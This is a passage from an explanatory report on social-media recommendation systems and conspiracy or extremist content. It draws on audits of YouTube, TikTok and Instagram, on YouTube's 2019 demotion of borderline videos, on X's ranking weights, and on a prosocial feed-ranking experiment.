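Viewers can also tell YouTube what they don't want. If the system ignored them whenever their viewing suggested otherwise, it would be hard to maintain that it gives people what they want. The August 2022 test measured this as well. After watching 40 videos on a topic, each bot tried one way of getting rid of it, up to 40 times:

| What the bot did | Average change in the topic's share of the home page |
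|---|---|
| Only refreshed the page | +32% |
| Opened recommended videos on the topic and disliked them | −30% |
| Watched politically neutral news | −38% |
| Disliked the videos it had watched | −45% |
| Clicked "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Deleted videos from its watch history | −77% |
| Clicked "Not interested" | −88% |

On the home page, clicking "Not interested" can outweigh the effect of 40 watched videos, and it works much better than watching something else. For the Alt-Right bots, it cut the share from 18% (nine recommendations across five accounts) to zero. With so few recommendations, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. No method significantly changed the recommendations beside a video.

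The "Don't recommend channel" button almost eliminated recommendations from the rejected channels, and most of the remaining recommendations on the topic came from other channels. In the survey that accompanied the test, people who had used this button still rated it 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness, above the 3.4 they gave "Not interested". They may have noticed that a channel was gone but not that similar ones had replaced it.

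Real users have had less success than the bots. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* describes a field study by Mozilla in which participants generally found YouTube's controls ineffective and said results took sustained effort. Some of them may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected, which the bots never did.

### When a pause counts as interest

On TikTok, the next video plays as soon as viewers swipe, without a click, so the system has to estimate their interest largely from how long they stay on each video. Two audits published in 2026 examined how the system responds.

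In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts through American servers, most of them in September 2025. Each account first searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it. It then spent about an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, usually for 15 days. A language model judged every video. If the video matched the account's topic and its stance, such as believing in a flat Earth, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. The accounts did the same with cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison, and skipped nearly everything else after a second or two.

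One group of 32 accounts started with only a divisive topic and watched cooking videos when TikTok happened to offer them. Each topic had eight accounts, which together received this many videos about it:

| Topic | Videos received |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat Earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

TikTok first recommended more and more flat-Earth videos, but after five days cooking videos began to replace them. Political videos rose after the first day to roughly 60–80% of the political accounts' feeds and stayed there except for brief drops to about 20% towards the end of the third and sixth days. When another 32 accounts started with both cooking and a divisive topic, almost all the videos recommended to them were about cooking from the beginning.

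The simplest form of the attention view doesn't easily explain the flat-Earth result. These accounts gave flat-Earth videos every sign of attention they could, and TikTok still moved their recommendations towards recipes. TikTok may have been limiting misinformation, or it may have had far more cooking videos to choose from. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains everything, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. But a hashtag count doesn't show how many videos take a particular side.

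The result also helps explain why YouTube's home pages changed so quickly in 2021. Schellingerhout's bots watched videos on only one topic, while these accounts also watched cooking videos whenever they appeared. Most real viewers have several interests, and each one gives the system something else to recommend. A lonely viewer with few other interests may be more like the bots.

On TikTok, accounts that supported the flat-Earth theory received mostly videos that supported it. Accounts that had started with debunking videos each received only about eight videos on the subject in 15 days, too few to tell whether TikTok also favored their side. TikTok seems to have had more videos to recommend to believers, possibly because more are made for them.

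The other audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when a viewer has had enough. The researchers used TikTok's mobile app and found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could treat accounts with identical pasts differently. They studied cooking, fitness and sports betting. After watching 25 videos on one of these topics from a search, an account scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed and watched any that were on the topic:

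| Topic | On-topic videos out of 200 | On-topic videos for an account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 | 17 |
| Sports betting | 89 | 3 |
| Fitness | 76 | 3 |

The researchers first tested refusal by making several copies of an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching them, and 16% for copies that skipped them. Other copies watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not interested". Their share fell to 4.75%, about the same as for an account with no history, so the refusal outweighed the watching just before it.

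Pressing "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten of 15 further runs and about equally well in the other five. But the button is easy to miss, because users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to find it.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts go back to watching the videos they had been refusing. They counted a relapse if such an account received significantly more of them than an account that kept refusing:

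| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A system that follows changing tastes should respond when someone returns to a subject, and few people would object if the subject were cooking. But a person trying to give up betting, or conspiracy videos, might want the system to keep applying an earlier refusal even if they briefly give in. The audit didn't test conspiracy videos, and its accounts refused more consistently than most people would.

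### A journalist's test of Instagram

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism, reported a fast change in Instagram's recommendations in *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram*. Its researchers opened a new account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the videos that Instagram suggested. In less than an hour, antisemitic posts filled nearly the whole feed. The Nexus Project blames Meta, Instagram's owner, for loosening its moderation in January 2025.

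The report prompted Harrison Dupré's test, in which she searched for neutral terms on a new account. Within an hour, her feed was full of antisemitic conspiracy theories, along with others, including one about NASA and the Mark of the Beast. When she repeated her first searches, the results, which had been mixed before, were almost entirely bigoted or conspiratorial. Juneja and colleagues found the opposite on YouTube, where viewing history hardly affected search results.

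Harrison Dupré reports in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (2026) that Meta told her the Nexus Project's report contained "factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations". The company added that hateful posts that break its rules had not become more prevalent since 2025. Even if that is right, a platform-wide figure can't show what one new account will see, and it leaves out posts that Meta's rules allow. Meta also objected to her own test, saying that opening an account specifically to engage with certain content doesn't represent genuine use.

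That objection has some force, because both testers opened antisemitic posts and so gave Instagram a signal to recommend more. According to Israel National News' *New report* (2026), an advocacy group called the Combat Antisemitism Movement claims that Instagram showed conspiracy theories and Nazi propaganda to users who had engaged only with mainstream self-improvement posts, which would be closer to unprompted promotion.

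Harrison Dupré's experience is one anecdote with no comparison account. A better test would be to open 20 new accounts on the same day, search for "synagogue" on half and "cathedral" on the other half, and then open the same number of posts on each account, chosen at random from its results. If conspiracy theories filled only the first group's feeds, the difference would have to come from what Instagram offers people who search for each word, because no one would have used the accounts to look for conspiracy theories.

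## What happened when platforms changed what they reward

A change to a platform's ranking is the most direct test of the competing views, because viewers' tastes stay roughly the same while the videos on their screens change. If a platform recommends fewer conspiracy videos, people will almost certainly watch fewer of them through recommendations. It is more useful to know whether they find the videos some other way, and whether they leave. These invented figures show how many hours of conspiracy videos people watch per day:

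| | Through recommendations | By other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After, if the demand view is right | 18 | 80 | 98 |
| After, if the attention view is right | 18 | 40 | 58 |

Viewing through recommendations falls by 70% in both cases, so that figure can't show which of the two views is right. If the feedback view is right, the result would at first look like the bottom row, but viewing by other routes would then fall too as fewer people developed the interest.

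Even a large fall in total viewing wouldn't prove that viewers disliked the videos, because people can't search for a video they have never heard of, even one they might have loved. But if most of the viewing disappeared without recommendations, demand alone would explain it poorly.

### YouTube's 2019 demotion

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content and fewer videos that "could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would affect less than 1% of the videos on YouTube, starting with a very small set in the United States. The videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

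Human evaluators judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or harmful, and YouTube trains a model to classify every other video similarly. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) calls borderline content a "nebulous class" that YouTube declines to define in detail, so outsiders can't check the company's figures against a list of videos.

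YouTube said in June 2019 that watch time from these recommendations had halved. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported more than 30 further changes since January and raised the estimated fall to 70%. By March 2021, according to a YouTube fact sheet, the company had extended the demotion to other countries, and watch time from recommendations had fallen there too.

The 70% figure covers only American watch time on borderline videos that YouTube recommended to people who didn't subscribe to the channel. The Washington Post described it as a fall in the average time Americans spent watching borderline videos, which would be a much larger change. Provided nobody found the videos another way, a 70% cut would reduce total watch time on them by 42% if recommendations to non-subscribers had accounted for 60% of the total, and by 14% if they had accounted for 20%. The Post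 noted that YouTube didn't say how much time people still spent on the videos.

The demotion added a penalty that could outweigh watch time, clicks and survey answers combined, but it didn't reduce the weight YouTube's formula gave to watch time. YouTube was already using satisfaction surveys by then, and they evidently hadn't kept these videos out of recommendations. Either the predicted survey ratings carried too little weight, as the attention view suggests, or many of the people who were recommended the videos liked them.

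### What the recommendations looked like from outside

The audit by Faddoul and colleagues deals specifically with conspiracy videos and covers the months before and after the announcement. The researchers began with the 250 most-subscribed English-language channels, followed recommendations until they had 12,000 channels, and kept about 1,100 that carried news and information. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, a program opened each channel's latest video without logging in and recorded the first 20 recommendations beside it. The researchers then ran their classifier on the day's 1,000 most recommended videos. They analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

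Conspiracy videos' share of these recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018. It began to fall steadily in April 2019, more than two months after the announcement, and briefly reached 3% in early June.

The peak is hard to explain by viewer demand. Up to a tenth of the recommendations were for conspiracy videos, even though the program had no viewing history and started from popular news and information channels. YouTube might have learned from other viewers of the same news videos that some of them liked conspiracies. But it recommended conspiracy videos to a visitor who had shown no sign of wanting them, which should be rare if demand drives recommendations.

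The researchers also calculated a second share that gave more weight to recommendations beside videos with more views, since more people would see them. This weighted share peaked at about 6%, reached its lowest point in May 2019 and then rose. By February 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of YouTube's announcement.

YouTube's 70% fall in watch time and the audit's 40% fall in conspiracy recommendations could both be right. If each remaining recommendation led to half as many minutes of viewing, watch time would fall by 70%. YouTube also included personalised recommendations, which the audit couldn't measure, and counted a different set of videos. For example, a film about alien pyramid builders meets the researchers' definition of a conspiracy video, but YouTube's evaluators may have thought it harmless.

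Much of the change came from YouTube recommending some channels less and others more. Ten channels, including David Icke's and X22Report, supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. The share from another five rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. These included Fox News, Science Channel and London Real, and most of the five mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones. Faddoul and colleagues suggest that YouTube was treating some large channels as trustworthy and so recommending their more dubious videos as well.

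The classifier may explain part of this shift, because it relied heavily on viewers' comments. If fans of the demoted channels moved to Fox News and commented there about the "deep state", the software would have flagged more Fox News videos even if the videos hadn't changed. That would suggest that viewers still wanted conspiracy content after the demotion and turned to what was still available.

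Faddoul and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the rebound, and each has a different bearing on the dispute:

- Creators may have worked out how to get around the demotion. This is the kind of response the feedback view expects.
- YouTube may have been replacing manual decisions with automated ones that worked less well. This would say nothing about viewers.
- YouTube may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. Complaints would be evidence of demand, while a fall in engagement would fit either of the simpler views.

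The audit couldn't show which was true, but it did find that YouTube could remove a subject from recommendations almost completely when it chose to. The program got very few recommendations for videos on the three subjects YouTube had named in January 2019, and none for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although many were on the site. It kept getting recommendations for videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory that grew out of coded messages from an anonymous user who claimed to know American government secrets. Political conspiracy theories like this one made up about an eighth of the conspiracy recommendations over the whole period.

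### Did the audience follow the videos?

The audit recorded what YouTube offered, not what people watched, so it can't fill in the "other routes" column of the first table. YouTube has the viewing data but has published only fragments of it. In his 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that "borderline viewing is down" and that most of the remaining views came from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers. If total viewing did fall, people didn't fully make up for the missing recommendations by finding the videos in other ways. But he gave no figure for the total, so we can't tell how large the fall was.

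Goodrow's target was to keep recommended views of borderline videos below 0.5% of all views on YouTube. People were already watching a billion hours a day in 2016, and 0.5% of that is five million hours, if views and hours are proportional. Tubefilter (2022) reported a far stronger claim from Mohan, that "significantly below 1%" of views of borderline videos came from recommendations. Goodrow had used the same phrase a few months earlier to describe borderline viewing that came from recommendations. Given his target, the 1% is more likely to be a share of all viewing on YouTube.

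The demotion also has no effect on links that people share elsewhere. Fortune (2020) reported that YouTube had begun treating QAnon videos as borderline in 2019, and that prominent ones had since received 80% fewer views from recommendations. But the videos regularly appeared in Facebook groups until Facebook banned QAnon. The QAnon channel PrayingMedic had almost 400,000 subscribers, and YouTube could still recommend its videos to them under the demotion.

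This looks like committed demand, at least among people who already followed QAnon. It doesn't show that links replaced the lost recommendations, because these reports contain no comparison of the number of shared links before and after the demotion. Some subscribers may also have found the channel through recommendations before 2019.

The exemption for subscribers also makes later evidence harder to interpret. In the browsing data that Chen and colleagues collected in 2020, most views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to similar channels. Viewer demand would explain that pattern, but so would a policy that stopped recommendations of such videos to almost everyone else.

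### Does the demotion still apply?

The demotion was probably still in force in 2026, although YouTube's recent statements are vaguer than its earlier ones. In June 2025 YouTube still promised on a policy page to "reduce recommendations of borderline content". Since then the company has mostly used broader language in its reports under European rules. In an August 2025 risk assessment, Google (2025) wrote that YouTube's recommendations elevate "high-quality voices", and conceded that an elevated risk from misleading information remained. YouTube's *Report September 2025* (2025) described raising high-quality information in recommendations and curbing harmful misinformation. In the next report, which Google filed for the second half of 2025, YouTube repeated an earlier answer about its policies because it had "no new information to share now".

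A policy can also stay in place while its effect weakens. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives some idea of what people were still watching. In October 2025, researchers collected posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain about health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. They drew a sample in which a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to appear as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers then judged each post in the sample. On YouTube, about 12% of the sample contained misinformation, up from about 8.5% in the spring.

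That doesn't contradict a target of 0.5%. If videos on these five subjects made up 4% of all YouTube viewing and 12% of them were misinformation, that misinformation would account for just under 0.5% of all viewing, even if every view came from a recommendation. The researchers also searched for terms such as "climate scam", which would have raised the proportion. They didn't separate conspiracy theories from other false claims, or recommended views from other views, so the increase doesn't show that YouTube relaxed the demotion.

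In their data, about 81% of the eligible YouTube channels that repeatedly spread misinformation appeared to be earning money on the platform, compared with 90% of eligible credible channels. This matters for the feedback view because a demoted creator loses viewers but still has a reason to continue if the remaining ones bring in money.

### When a limit raises watch time

YouTube began demoting tabloid-style videos in 2015, after noticing them on people's home pages. These aren't necessarily conspiracy videos, but the 0.5% rise in watch time that Goodrow reported is a problem for the simplest attention view, because a ranking that already maximises watch time can't gain from a restriction. If *R* is the set of all possible rankings, *R′* is the smaller set that obeys the limit, and *W(r)* is the watch time that ranking *r* produces, then

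$$\max_{r\in R'} W(r)\;\le\;\max_{r\in R} W(r)$$

Watch time rose, so the unrestricted ranking can't have been maximising it over those months. It might have been maximising something shorter-term, such as the length of each visit. Suppose that with tabloid videos people make 20 visits a month of 30 minutes each, or 600 minutes in total. Without them, people make 20.8 visits of 29 minutes each, or 603 minutes, about 0.5% more. A system that learned only from single visits would keep the tabloid videos. The ranking might also have given too much weight to clicks, which lurid headlines attract even when the video is dull.

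Either way, a platform doesn't always lose viewing time when it stops promoting sensational videos.

Facebook got a similar result in 2019. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described the experiment to Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. For a test group, Facebook removed quality signals from its ranking, such as predictions of whether a post was clickbait or came from an authoritative source. The group used Facebook less. If they had wanted the lower-quality posts that the usual ranking held back, they should have used it more. The experiment covered posts of every kind, so the result may not hold for conspiracy theories.

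In the same interview, Ravi Iyer, who had worked at Facebook's parent company, recalled publishers saying that the company's incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. This supports the feedback view's claim that creators respond to what a platform rewards. It also means a test on a small group of users will miss part of the effect, because publishers have little reason to change their content for so few people.

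### How likes can stand in for replies on X

Platforms can also change how the formula combines its predictions. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, studied this using the ranking code that X published in 2023. X multiplied the predicted probability of a reply by 13.5, of a retweet by 1 and of a like by 0.5, and added the results, along with some other terms. A reply seems to dominate, but 27 likes are worth as much as one reply, and likes are much more common. Here are two invented posts:

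| | Weight | Careful argument | Alarming claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a reply | 13.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a retweet | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Score | | 0.61 | 0.635 |

The alarming claim ranks first even though X expects it to get only a quarter as many replies as the other post. In August 2026 X published new weights, including a weight of 5 for a reply. If the other two weights stayed the same, the alarming claim would score 0.55 and the other post 0.27, a much larger lead than under the old weights.

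Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility", because enough quick reactions can always make up for missing replies. They argue that it helps unreliable sources. They compared posts with similar total engagement in a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 American election. Replies made up 33% of all replies, retweets and quotes for posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% for posts linking to mainstream news.

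Their remedy is to hold back a post's score unless the system expects enough replies and quotes:

$$S=S_{\text{sum}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_{\text{slow}}-\theta)/c}}$$

Here *S*<sub>sum</sub> is the ordinary score, *S*<sub>slow</sub> is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes, *θ* is the threshold, and *c* sets how sharply the penalty takes effect. With *θ* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, the careful argument keeps 92% of its score and ends with 0.56, while the alarming claim keeps 16% and ends with 0.10.

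Li and Gao tested this in a simulation with 2,500 posts linking to low-credibility sites and 2,500 linking to mainstream news. A typical post was shown about 100 times. They measured how far each rule shifted the difference in average exposure between the two groups:

| Change to the formula | Shift in exposure |
|---|---|
| Halve the weight on replies | 1.5 towards low-credibility posts |
| Use X's 2026 weights | No significant change |
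| Require predicted replies or quotes | 37.8 away from low-credibility posts |

They also tried 2,083 ways of setting the weights. Of these, 74.3% shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts, and only 1% had at least half the effect of the threshold. Counting replies and quotes but not likes or retweets had only 7% of the threshold's effect.

Among the posts Li and Gao used to check the simulation, those from low-credibility sites already averaged only about a third as many impressions on X as the others. The threshold therefore widens the gap, though Li and Gao describe it as narrowing one. The change is also modest as a share of all exposure. A threshold of 2 cut the low-credibility share by about 8%, so a share of 20% would become 18.4%.

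It also isn't clear that the effect depends on replies. As a check, Li and Gao built a threshold that required likes and retweets instead. It shifted exposure by 12.1 less than the original, which implies that it had about two thirds of the effect. Much of the benefit may therefore come from any steep threshold, since mainstream posts tended to have higher predicted engagement overall. However, only the threshold based on replies demoted posts that relied on quick reactions.

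Replies can also be hasty. Li and Gao treat them as thoughtful because they take effort to write, but annoyance prompts many of them.

For conspiracy theories, the most important limit is that the labels describe a post's source, not its claim. The list of low-credibility sites includes some that promote conspiracy theories among many other unreliable sites. When a language model rated the claims in 400 of the posts, the threshold demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. A second check, using 805 posts that X's users had marked as misleading, gave a result in the same direction. A post claiming that an election was stolen can provoke hundreds of replies and easily pass the threshold.

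The simulation supports one part of the attention view. The simulated users' tastes stayed fixed while their exposure changed, so what people see depends on how a platform combines its predictions as well as on what people like. YouTube's 2019 ranker multiplied its predictions instead of adding them, so one prediction near zero could lower the whole score. Li and Gao also tested a multiplicative rule and found that it mainly demoted posts with little engagement of any kind. The simulation doesn't show how real users would respond, because simulated users couldn't leave X or search for posts they had missed.

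### Six months with a different feed

Real users could do both in the experiment that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran during and after the 2024 American election. A browser extension changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. About 2,700 of them kept each platform's usual ranking as a comparison group. The rest got one of five alternatives:

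- Move up posts that show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- Do the same, and move down insults and moral outrage.
- Replace some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties.
- Add news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

On average, the new feeds made people slightly less hostile to the other party. An index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The second and fifth alternatives had the clearest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

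People didn't leave in large numbers. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise on X is another case in which people spent longer on a feed the platform hadn't chosen, so X's own ranking can't have been maximizing these users' desktop use.

But with the new feeds, an index of the quality of users' experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. This gives the demand view some support, since it suggests the usual rankings were showing people some things they liked better. It also means the extra time on X isn't good evidence of satisfaction. People can spend longer on a feed they enjoy less, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts.

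The experiment didn't measure exposure to conspiracy theories or belief in them, and none of the three platforms is mainly for video. Two of the alternatives only reordered posts, so a conspiracy theory in a calm and curious tone might have moved up. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Anyone who missed the posts it had pushed down could still find the usual feed on a phone.
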